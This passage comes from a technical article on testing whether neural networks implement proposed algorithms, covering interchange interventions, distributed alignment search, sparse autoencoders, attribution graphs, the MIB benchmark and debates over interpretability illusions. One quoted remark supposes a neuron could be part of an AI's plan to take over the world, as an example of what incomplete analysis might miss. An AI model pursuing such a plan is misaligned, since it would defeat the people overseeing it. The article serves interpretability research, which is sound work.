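| ablation or a test of a circuit | input → output ← whether the experimenter has ablated something |

LIME, a popular explanation method, belongs in the first row. It fits a simple model, such as a decision tree, to a network's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. It does not connect the tree's structure, however rich, to the network's internal states.

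Activation patching with a value from another input is an interchange intervention on the network. Without a matching intervention on an algorithm, it measures an effect but does not test a prediction. The terms are not quite settled. In an earlier version of their paper, Geiger and colleagues proposed treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but the journal version uses "activation patch" for any intervention on a hidden vector. Path patching is an interchange intervention in which the copied value comes from a run that already contained an intervention.

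In mediation analysis, the simple model also needs an arrow straight from the input to the output unless the indirect effect equals the total effect for every pair of inputs. In the earlier numerical example, the indirect effect was 6 and the total effect was 9, so the model needs the extra arrow.

For ablation, the simple model has a yes-or-no variable for whether the experimenter ablated the component, but no variable for the concept the component may represent. Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT can therefore show that BERT's predictions depend on that information, but not how BERT uses it.

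*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, comes closer to testing an algorithm. The researcher states an algorithm and says which of its variables each part of the network corresponds to. The procedure then starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Where the hypothesis implies that a connection doesn't matter, replace the activation passing along it with one from a random input.
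2. Where the connection does matter, replace the activation with one from a random input that gives the algorithm's variable the same value as the base input does.
3. Treat the activations that feed into these in the same way, until reaching the network's inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. The second step is enough to reject the wrong algorithm for the maximum network. With (3, 5) as the base, (1, 7) is an acceptable replacement because the second number is larger in both. Copying Y1 = 0 and Y2 = 6 from (1, 7) changes the output from 5 to ½(0 + 6 + 8) = 7, although the algorithm implies it should stay the same.

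Scrubbing uses the algorithm only to determine which inputs are interchangeable. As Geiger and colleagues point out, it doesn't intervene on the algorithm, so it does not establish that interventions on the network correspond to interventions on the algorithm. In the equality task, scrubbing would swap one matching pair for another and check that the answer stays the same. Interchange interventions also swap a matching pair for one that doesn't match and check that the answer changes as predicted.

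Being able to control a network is even weaker evidence that it carries out a stated algorithm. In activation steering, researchers push a language model towards some behaviour, for example by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Geiger and colleagues note that a successful interchange analysis implies this kind of control, but the reverse is not true. For example, if a unit has the same activation on every input, interchange interventions on it can never change the output, but setting it to an unusual value might. Such a unit may be useful for steering even though it plays no part in how the network tells one input from another.

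### From handmade networks to language models

Each variable in the handmade equality network has its own units, but training doesn't guarantee this. Geiger also trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units on the equality task. It correctly answered nearly all of 10,000 test examples, which contained objects it had not seen in training. Neither this result nor inspecting the weights shows whether the network computes Y1 and Y2. Geiger and colleagues report that the tree-shaped algorithm can be a constructive abstraction of a trained network when a learned rotation of the activations replaces the individual units.

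It is also hard to know which algorithm to propose for a language model. An early experiment avoided this problem by using an artificial version of natural language inference, a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Zur's *Nested Hierarchical Structure with MQNLI* describes this version, in which each sentence contains several quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some"). A known causal model generates the data by combining the meanings of the parts step by step. In 2021, Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts aligned this model with networks trained on the task. A network based on BERT approximately followed the model's structure, while a simpler network showed no sign of it. This is good evidence that training can produce a stepwise algorithm of this kind, but much weaker evidence about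 how BERT handles ordinary text, where no known algorithm generates the right answers.

By 2025, researchers had a shared benchmark for methods that locate an algorithm's variables in language models. The best results came from methods that used the algorithm to learn a rotation of the activations. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features without using the algorithm, did no better than individual neurons. However, a search guided by the algorithm also has more freedom to find a match, and the test provably becomes trivial if activations can be mapped to variables in any way at all.

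## Choosing which neurons, directions or features to intervene on

In a trained network, unlike the handmade one for the equality task, a variable may not have units of its own, so the researcher has to decide what to swap in an interchange intervention. If they swap the wrong activations, even the correct algorithm will fail the test.

### Two bits rotated by 20 degrees

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes x1 AND x2. Its two hidden neurons store the input bits in a coordinate system turned by 20 degrees:

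Y1 = 0.94·x1 + 0.34·x2  
Y2 = −0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

(0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees.) The output formula undoes the rotation and adds the two bits, which comes to

sum = 1.28·Y1 + 0.60·Y2

The output is 1 if this sum is 2, and 0 otherwise. The network is right on all four inputs.

The obvious algorithm stores both bits separately and returns 1 if both are 1. Suppose we align Y1 with the first bit and test the alignment with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. In the algorithm, the first bit becomes 1 and the second is still 1, so the answer should be 1.

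| Run | Y1 | Y2 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base (0, 1) | 0.34 | 0.94 | 1 | 0 |
| source (1, 0) | 0.94 | −0.34 | 1 | 0 |
| base, with the neuron Y1 from the source | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.77 | 0 |
| base, with the first *bit* from the source | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 |

Swapping the neuron gives the wrong output. For the last row, we first rotate both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, which recovers (0, 1) and (1, 0). We then swap the first coordinate, which gives (1, 1), and rotate the result forward again. This changes both neurons, because each holds part of the first bit. The algorithm was correct, and the neuron swap failed because the alignment was wrong.

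Over all 16 combinations of base and source, the rotated alignment always agrees with the algorithm and the neuron alignment agrees 13 times. That gives the neuron alignment an accuracy of 0.81, but a unit with no effect on the output would have scored 0.75. All three failures are among the four combinations for which the algorithm returns 1. The fault is even harder to detect with a looser output rule. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a nearly identical network that returns 1 whenever its two neurons add up to more than 1.8. In that network, swapping the first neuron fails for only one of the 16 combinations.

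### Distributed alignment search

In the small network, anyone can read the rotation off the weights. Nobody knows the right rotation for a language model, so the same paper introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network (a layer and, in a language model, a token), and a number of coordinates k. The network and the algorithm stay fixed throughout. The search then goes as follows:

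1. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R. Multiplying a vector by R rotates or reflects it without stretching it, and multiplying by the transpose Rᵀ undoes this.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and save the hidden vectors h(base) and h(source).
3. Compute R·h(base) and R·h(source). Overwrite the first k coordinates of the former with those of the latter, multiply by Rᵀ, and continue the base run with the resulting vector.
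4. Make the matching interchange intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm's answer is the target.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the network's output more like the target, and repeat with other pairs.
6. Freeze R and measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs that played no part in the training.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis. The training signal is the output the algorithm would produce after the intervention. As in the equality task, this output may not be the right answer for either input.

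The last step guards against overfitting, which is a risk because R has many adjustable parameters. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) tries several values of k and evaluates the final alignment on held-out interventions. The tables in the original DAS paper report accuracy on the training pairs, so they are better evidence that a fitting rotation exists than that it generalizes to new inputs.

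With that caveat, rotation did much better than using single neurons. In a trained network with 16 units per layer, a rotation of the first layer matched both equality variables with an IIA of 1.00. The best alignment from a search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one reached 0.73. A rival algorithm, which stores the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step, reached at most 0.53 in the same network. Because this algorithm solves the task equally well, only the interventions could provide evidence against it.

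Even when the score is perfect, the network may not have computed the variable yet and may only be storing what it needs to compute it later. Geiger and colleagues checked this by learning a second rotation within the coordinates they had found. In the equality network, the second rotation could not isolate the identity of the first object (an IIA of 0.51), so the coordinates seem to hold the relation itself. They also trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "taxi" in place of "car". DAS found coordinates in BERT's ninth layer that behaved exactly like a variable for the relation between the two words. But a second rotation within those coordinates isolated the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 0.98, so BERT was apparently still storing the two words separately.

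### Boundless DAS and the Alpaca study

For a vector with 1,024 coordinates, DAS would in principle have to run once for every possible k. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which avoids this search by learning k along with the rotation R. It sets each rotated coordinate to a weighted average of its base and source values, and training gradually pushes the weights to 0 or 1. In successful runs, a variable took up only 5 to 10 per cent of the vector.

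They applied the method to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that was large for such work in 2023. The instruction was to say yes only if an item cost between, say, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca answered correctly 85 per cent of the time. The researchers tested four algorithms, all of which are correct on every input:

| What the algorithm stores before answering | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
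|---|---|---|
| whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| that, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| the midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| the two limits as a single variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The last column helps in interpreting the others, because 0.72 is not far above what a random rotation achieves. The top two algorithms are compatible, since dropping one variable from the second gives the first.

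Each score is the best over many layers and token positions, and the rotation matrix R has 16.8 million entries, so the transfer tests are more convincing than the scores. A rotation learned with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars worked equally well with limits of 2.51 and 5.51 (0.94 and 0.95). Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the IIA only to 0.83. In an untrained network of the same design, the method reached 0.69, about as good as always giving the most common answer, but that alignment scored zero on all the transfer tests.

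On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA was still 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right output. They also warn that a failed search proves little, because the variable may be present in a form that no rotation can isolate, or the researcher may have tested the wrong algorithm.

### Sparse autoencoder features as variables

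DAS can only look for variables that someone has already proposed. A sparse autoencoder needs no such hypothesis. It is a small network that re-expresses an activation vector h as a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from the list:

f = ReLU(W·h + b)  
reconstruction = D·f + c

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the features. Each feature's direction in the activations is a column of D. People or language models name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

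To use a feature as a causal variable, the researcher can move the base activations along the feature's direction d until the feature has its source value:

h′ = h(base) + (f(source) − f(base))·d

An intervention can change an autoencoder's features while leaving alone the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This intervention is well defined, but the autoencoder's training does not require its features to match the variables of the network's algorithm.

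In the rotated network, a feature can be easy to name and still fail as a variable of the algorithm. Two features, one for each bit, would reconstruct the hidden layer perfectly. So would three features, for "only the first bit is on", "only the second bit is on" and "both are on". With directions of length 1, the three-feature version has the smaller penalty, because on (1, 1) it has one feature at 1.41 instead of two at 1. But if (0, 1) is the base and (1, 1) is the source, swapping the "only the first bit is on" feature changes nothing, because it is zero on both inputs. The network's output stays at 0, whereas the algorithm returns 1 when its first bit is swapped.

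Joshi and colleagues classify the usual evidence for such features as associational. A good reconstruction shows that a sparse description of the activations exists, but not that it is the only one. Readable labels are not conclusive either, because automatic labelling can score well even on random structure.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in the network. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it predicts the output of a feed-forward module from the module's input, so it approximates a step of the computation. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* lists both among current methods for breaking activations into features and finding the circuits that combine them.

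In 2025, Anthropic used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a language model arrives at its next token on a single prompt. The method has four steps:

1. Train transcoders to imitate the feed-forward modules, and put them in the modules' place. The result is called a replacement model.
2. For the chosen prompt, fix the attention patterns at their original values and add the transcoders' errors back as constants, so that the output matches the original model's.
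3. Calculate how much each active feature, token and error contributes directly to each later feature and to the output. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
4. Remove the small contributions and group related features, which leaves a graph that a person can read.

One of Anthropic's graphs is for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It has a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin".

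This is a causal graph of the replacement model, and the original may compute the same output by different steps, just as the two XOR networks do. Adding the errors back as constants makes the replacement's output match the original's on this prompt, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the part of the original model that the errors stand for might change when another part does.

Researchers therefore have to treat the graph as a set of hypotheses and test them on the original model. For the Dallas prompt, Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the model's activations, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This result supports the intermediate step through Texas but doesn't verify the graph's other arrows, each of which is a separate prediction.

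### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers have proposed many units to intervene on, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test for comparing them. It has two tracks, one for locating circuits and one for locating the variables of a stated algorithm. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the tasks include identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic and answering multiple-choice questions. Researchers submit their circuits or features, and the organisers test them on private data.

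To find circuits, each method ranks the connections between components. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked connections, at several sizes from 0.1 per cent of the network upwards, and measures each circuit's faithfulness while the other connections carry values from a contrasting input. One score averages the gap between the circuit and the full model over all sizes, so zero is best.

The best method overall was a refinement of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs instead of using one. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, it scored 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Patching every connection exactly scored 0.02 on that task in GPT-2 but 0.49 in a small Qwen model, where the refined approximation scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples, because it is slow, and that effects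 measured one connection at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. The backup heads in GPT-2 make the second explanation plausible.

The benchmark also includes one artificial network with a known circuit. On that network, the method that did best overall ranked the true connections above the others slightly less well than plain attribution patching (0.71 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect), and a different refinement scored highest, at 0.81. A single artificial network is limited evidence, but the result suggests that the circuit that best preserves behaviour is not necessarily the one closest to the true circuit.

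*Variables.* The second track uses interchange interventions. For addition, the proposed variable is the carried one. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the carry changes from 1 to 0, so the model should answer 32 instead of 42. These are some results for Llama-3.1, as the average IIA over layers in per cent, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | DAS | Selected coordinates | Selected autoencoder features | Whole vector |
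|---|---|---|---|---|
| position of the right answer in a list | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| carried one in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS unsurprisingly leads, because it uses the algorithm to build its directions, while the methods in the next two columns use the algorithm only to choose among existing units. Autoencoder features did no better than the vector's original coordinates. This is a more serious problem for the features than trailing DAS, since they are meant to be better units than the coordinates. The carry results are weak for every method and at chance in Gemma-2. Perhaps these models don't add by carrying.

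Later in 2025, a competition on the same benchmark improved several scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that averaging the rankings of four circuit methods raised a second score, which is higher for circuits that perform well, from 1.85 to 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2. A score above 1 means that the circuits typically favour the right name more strongly than the full model does, so they leave out parts of the model that work against that name. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample to the next. This usually brought circuits as close to the full model as the best earlier methods did, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 the gap between circuit and model was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the earlier overall winner.

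Only one team entered the track for variables. It added a non-linear function to DAS during training, which raised the average IIA for a city's continent in Llama-3.1 from 75 to 84 and for its country from 58 to 70. The function did not help with the carry variable. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone accepts the gains, because a flexible enough function can appear to find variables that the network doesn't have.

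### The dispute over single neurons

The main argument for intervening on directions and learned features is that single neurons mix too many unrelated functions to be interpreted. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that this view of neurons is mostly wrong. The essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length, gives preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. The positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation are counted separately, as two "poles". About 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

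A well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, had taken it as evidence of superposition, in which a network represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons because the concepts rarely occur together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times (2026), it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

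The essay attributes most of the remaining mixture to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron responds to a wider range of inputs as training goes on. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The Hindustan Times reports that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, worries that understanding some of what a neuron does is much easier than guaranteeing a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might, in combination with one for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world.

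The criterion, "one main job, often with small related offshoots", is also loose. It would cover the "iy" neuron, and someone determined to find a common theme can usually think of one. This looseness also makes progress hard to measure. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. As Mowshowitz points out about the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent, the figures aren't comparable. Still, a lenient standard alone would not explain why a single description sometimes also predicts what a neuron does not respond to.

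The benchmark results don't refute Cammarata. The "neurons" that did worse than DAS were mostly coordinates of the vector that passes between layers, whereas the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL are units inside its feed-forward modules. These modules apply a non-linear function to each unit separately, which gives single units a special status that coordinates of the shared vector lack. The rotated network has no such function in its hidden layer, so nothing ties its bits to particular neurons. The trained equality network is a better counterexample, because it applies ReLU to every unit and single neurons still matched its variables much less well than a rotation did. But it was tiny, and Cammarata argues that larger models have narrower neurons.

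If Cammarata is right, causal tests would be simpler and less prone to false positives. Researchers could swap the network's actual units, without reconstruction error or a replacement model. They also wouldn't need to train a rotation, which would reduce the risk of fitting one to chance structure or finding a direction that affects the output only through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

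The tests would still be necessary, since knowing when a neuron is active doesn't reveal its effect on later layers. A variable may also need several neurons even if each has a clear role, like the four units that compare two shapes in the handmade equality network. Nanda's example has this problem, because swapping one neuron at a time would miss an effect that requires two. The test cases would also have to include the offshoots. To test whether a neuron means "iy", a researcher should copy its activation from a sentence containing "do it yourself" and from one containing "diy", and predict the output each time.

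## How an intervention can create the effect it seems to find

An intervention can produce the output that an algorithm predicts by a route the network never takes on ordinary inputs, because the intervention may create combinations of activations that no input produces. One of the earlier experiments on the counting network created such a combination. When we ran the network on (0, 1) with h2 set to its value on (1, 1), h1 and h2 were both 1. Each value occurs on real inputs, but the two never occur together, because h2 is 0 whenever h1 is 1. With two hidden units, it is easy to work out what such a combination does. In a language model, it might trigger computations that play no part in normal runs, and the output alone would not reveal this.

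### Activations that no input produces

Such combinations are hard to avoid. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a geometric argument. Suppose the natural activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one input's activation is at (r, 0) and another's is at (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of the first activation into the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper proves that boxes with sides parallel to the axes are the only convex shapes in which swapping coordinates between two points always gives points inside the shape.

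The researchers also tested three methods on language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. They compared altered and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points in one set must move to match another set. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other, though this doesn't show that the divergence matters.

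An unnatural activation doesn't matter if the difference doesn't affect later steps. The *null space* of a weight matrix consists of the directions that the matrix maps to zero, so moving an activation vector along one of them changes nothing downstream. Some other changes are harmless too. Suppose later layers use only the sign of an activation, and that activation is usually large when a second one is large. Changing the first from 9 to 1 while the second stays large may create an unnatural pair, but the output stays the same because the sign does.

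The damaging case is an intervention that turns on a unit which is silent on natural inputs. In the paper's example, four activations feed three units, and the network assigns an input to class A if the units add up to more than zero:

u1 = ReLU(0.75·a1 + 0.25·a2 + 0.5·a4 − 0.5)  
u2 = ReLU(a2 − 0.5)  
u3 = ReLU(a1 + a2 − a3 − a4)

To turn class B into class A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

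| Activations | u1 | u2 | u3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first B plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second B plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B vectors now count as A, but the first one's score comes entirely from u3, which is zero for every natural input. The paper suggests moving the altered vectors to the nearest point between the two natural A vectors. Both land on (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is 0 and the effect disappears. This check has its own weakness, because no input produces that midpoint either, and the network would not classify it as A even though it is the average of the two natural A vectors.

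A hidden unit can also have effects that the experimenter doesn't see. Suppose a later layer gives class A a score of u1 + u2 + 0.5·u3, class B a constant 0.25, and class C a score of u3 + v − 1, where v depends on the context. After the intervention on the first B vector, A and B tie at 0.25, and the network breaks ties in favour of A. If v is 0, A wins and the experiment looks fine. If v is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and wins, although it would score −0.1 on any natural activations in that context. The paper calls this a dormant behavioural change, and someone who tested only contexts with v = 0 would miss it.

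### Keeping interventions close to natural activations

The paper's remedy is an extra training objective for DAS, the counterfactual latent loss. For each intervention, the researchers take natural activation vectors in which the algorithm's variables have the values they should have after the swap. The average of these vectors is the target t. If h′ is the vector that the intervention produces, the loss is

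½·‖h′ − t‖² − ½·cos(h′, t)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. In a rerun of the Alpaca price experiment, adding a small amount of this loss reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA. Inputs with the right combination of values were rare in that dataset, so the researchers had to generate one for each intervention.

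They then tried a version of the loss that applies only to the coordinates DAS assigns to a variable. They created synthetic activation vectors with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise, and trained a small classifier to sort them into ten classes. The earth mover's distance along the two features was 0.032 with the ordinary DAS objective and 0.007 with the new loss. The IIA was almost the same, at 0.997 and 0.9988.

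When the researchers learned an alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another, the new loss gave better accuracy. Across 30 trained alignments, divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy on the other group. But the 30 came from only three kinds of training (the ordinary objective, the new loss, or both), so the correlation may largely reflect differences between those kinds. The researchers say that less divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out. The target is also an average, and may itself be a vector that no input produces, like the midpoint above.

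*The Tangled Web They Weave* avoids unnatural activations by changing the input instead of overwriting neurons. The method adjusts the input step by step until the chosen neurons reach zero, and records which other neurons change along the way. This makes it hard to separate neurons that vary together. On the input (1, 1), the counting network has h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. The nearest input that brings h2 to zero is (0.5, 0.5), where h1 has also fallen to 1, and the output is 1. Setting h2 alone to zero would have given an output of 2. So far, the evidence for the method comes from small networks that classify points in a plane by quadrant.

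### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how DAS can find a direction that controls the output although the network doesn't normally use it. Their smallest example has three hidden units:

a = x  
b = 0  
c = x  
y = 2b + c

The network outputs its input, and the signal travels through c. Unit a is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit b is dormant: changing it would affect the output, but no input changes it. Swapping either one alone between two inputs does nothing. Swapping the component along the direction halfway between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, has the same effect on the output as swapping c:

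| Run | a | b | c | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| base, with c from the source | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| base, with the halfway component from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The two inputs differ by 4 in a, and the swap splits that difference between a and b. Unit a carries the information about the source, and b produces the effect.

Makelov and colleagues expect such pairs to be common in the feed-forward modules of transformers. In GPT-2 small, each module has 3,072 hidden units, and a matrix maps their activations to a vector of 768 numbers. The matrix's null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. Activations can vary with the input along these dimensions without affecting the module's output.

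Makelov and colleagues then returned to the task of identifying indirect objects to look for a real case. The feed-forward module of layer 8 lies between the heads that pass on the position of the repeated name and the name movers that use that position. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this module. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the module and another in the vector that passes from layer 8 to layer 9. The table shows how much patching from a sentence with the names in the other order reduced the model's preference for the right name, as a percentage. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

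| What they patched | Feed-forward module | Vector between layers |
|---|---|---|
| everything | −8 | 123.6 |
| the learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| the same direction without its null-space part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| the null-space part alone | 0 | 13.9 |

(No direction in the vector between layers is in the null space of everything that follows, so there they used the directions that three name movers ignore when deciding where to attend.)

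One direction in the module had a large effect, although replacing the whole module's activations slightly helped the model. Removing the direction's null-space part eliminated most of the effect, even though that part has no effect by itself. These results come from sentences with new names and templates, so testing on new data did not expose the problem. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the module's weights with random numbers.

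They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole module had almost no effect. They also showed that a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention stops working without its null-space part. The edit may therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, which could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact.

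### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, object to the word "illusion". They point out that a direction can be faithful and still lie partly in the null space of the next matrix, because natural activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and nothing makes those directions avoid the null space.

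They illustrate this with unit c, the real pathway in the small network. The output depends only on 2b + c, so the part of c's direction outside the null space is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20 per cent of the full effect. The test that removes the null-space part would therefore reject the correct direction.

That figure depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length, which is less than 1. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales such vectors to length 1. In this example, rescaling removes the loss and the output becomes 5, although Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make the loss larger. The halfway direction also passes the rescaled test. Without rescaling, the halfway direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the correct direction does. Neither version of the test can identify the real pathway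 in this network, so the dispute has to be decided on the evidence from language models.

Wu and colleagues also consider that evidence weak. Patching the direction in the feed-forward module made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they count as a null result. They also say the percentage of lost preference can mislead, since a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as losing about half of it. But that example starts from a near tie, whereas GPT-2 normally assigns the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. Losing almost half of that preference, measured in logits, is a substantial effect for one direction in one module.

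Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction has thousands of adjustable numbers, so a search could easily find one that makes the model give the source's answer for that pair but does nothing useful for any other.

The two groups mostly agree about what happens in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found a direction in the vector after layer 8 with an IIA of 70 per cent, and one in the feed-forward module with an IIA of 4 per cent. The groups disagree about how to describe a direction that controls the output while its module as a whole contributes nothing. In rotated coordinates, the small network computes x as x − x + x, and the halfway direction carries one of the copies. Wu and colleagues would regard real cases of this as interesting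 causal structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the small network, but find it implausible that so many feed-forward modules contain pairs of copies that cancel exactly.

The experiments don't settle which description is better. The result for the whole module is enough to reject the claim that the module passes on the name's position in normal runs, but a direction's overlap with the null space is not enough.

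### Parasite features

The problem can arise even when neither direction is dormant or disconnected. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes alignments that join two directions the network uses for unrelated purposes, or one it uses and one it doesn't.

Suppose a network represents the subject of a sentence with two numbers. The first is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and has no effect on the verb. The second represents grammatical number, and the verb is plural when it is positive. The base is "the man", at (−1, −0.5), and the source is "the woman", at (1, −0.5). Both take a singular verb. Now we swap the component along the 45-degree direction, (1, 1)/√2:

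1. The source minus the base is (2, 0).
2. The component of this difference along the 45-degree direction is (1, 1).
3. Adding it to the base gives (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural.

Gender seems to control the verb. Intervening in the other direction, from "the man" into "the woman", gives (0, −1.5) and a singular verb, as predicted by an algorithm that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects. The algorithm fails only when both subjects are feminine, because the intervention then changes nothing and the verb stays singular. Comparing the algorithm with the network's ordinary outputs would therefore expose this parasite, but a parasite is harder to detect when the algorithm gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

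A rotation can pass on an existing difference but cannot enlarge it. If gender were −0.2 or +0.2, a rotation could add at most 0.2 to the second number, and the verb would stay singular. An invertible linear map can enlarge the difference. It could measure the difference along (1, 0) and apply it along (1, 5), which would move the base from (−0.2, −0.5) to (0.2, 1.5). Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

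Their experiments used maps that rotate the whole activation vector and then apply a linear map to just two coordinates. For agreement, they trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, and tested them on 50 new pairs. In the small open models Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible maps had a stronger effect than rotations. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best flexible map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did just as well, multiplying the odds by about 13, compared with 12 for the flexible maps. Restricting the search to rotations therefore doesn't guarantee that it will avoid parasites.

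Researchers have proposed that models add by carrying, whereas nobody would propose that gender controls verb number. Llama-3.1 gets more than 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, but in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, distributed alignment search (DAS) with rotations did poorly on the variable for the carried one. Sutter and colleagues' more flexible map succeeded on that variable in layer 20.

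They then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2 and so on, instead of 10. Accuracy was at least 96.6 per cent for every amount from 1 to 10. Since no sensible method of addition uses a carry to change the answer by 3, success with 10 is hardly evidence that the model has a carry variable there.

Two further results support this reading. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two learned coordinates and recorded the output at each. The activations for sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

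They also erased the two coordinates from Llama's activations. Accuracy on sums fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while erasing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The model hardly relies on these coordinates for addition, although backup components might have compensated for some of the damage. These results don't rule out a carry variable in another form, such as one that no linear map can isolate.

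### What the checks can catch

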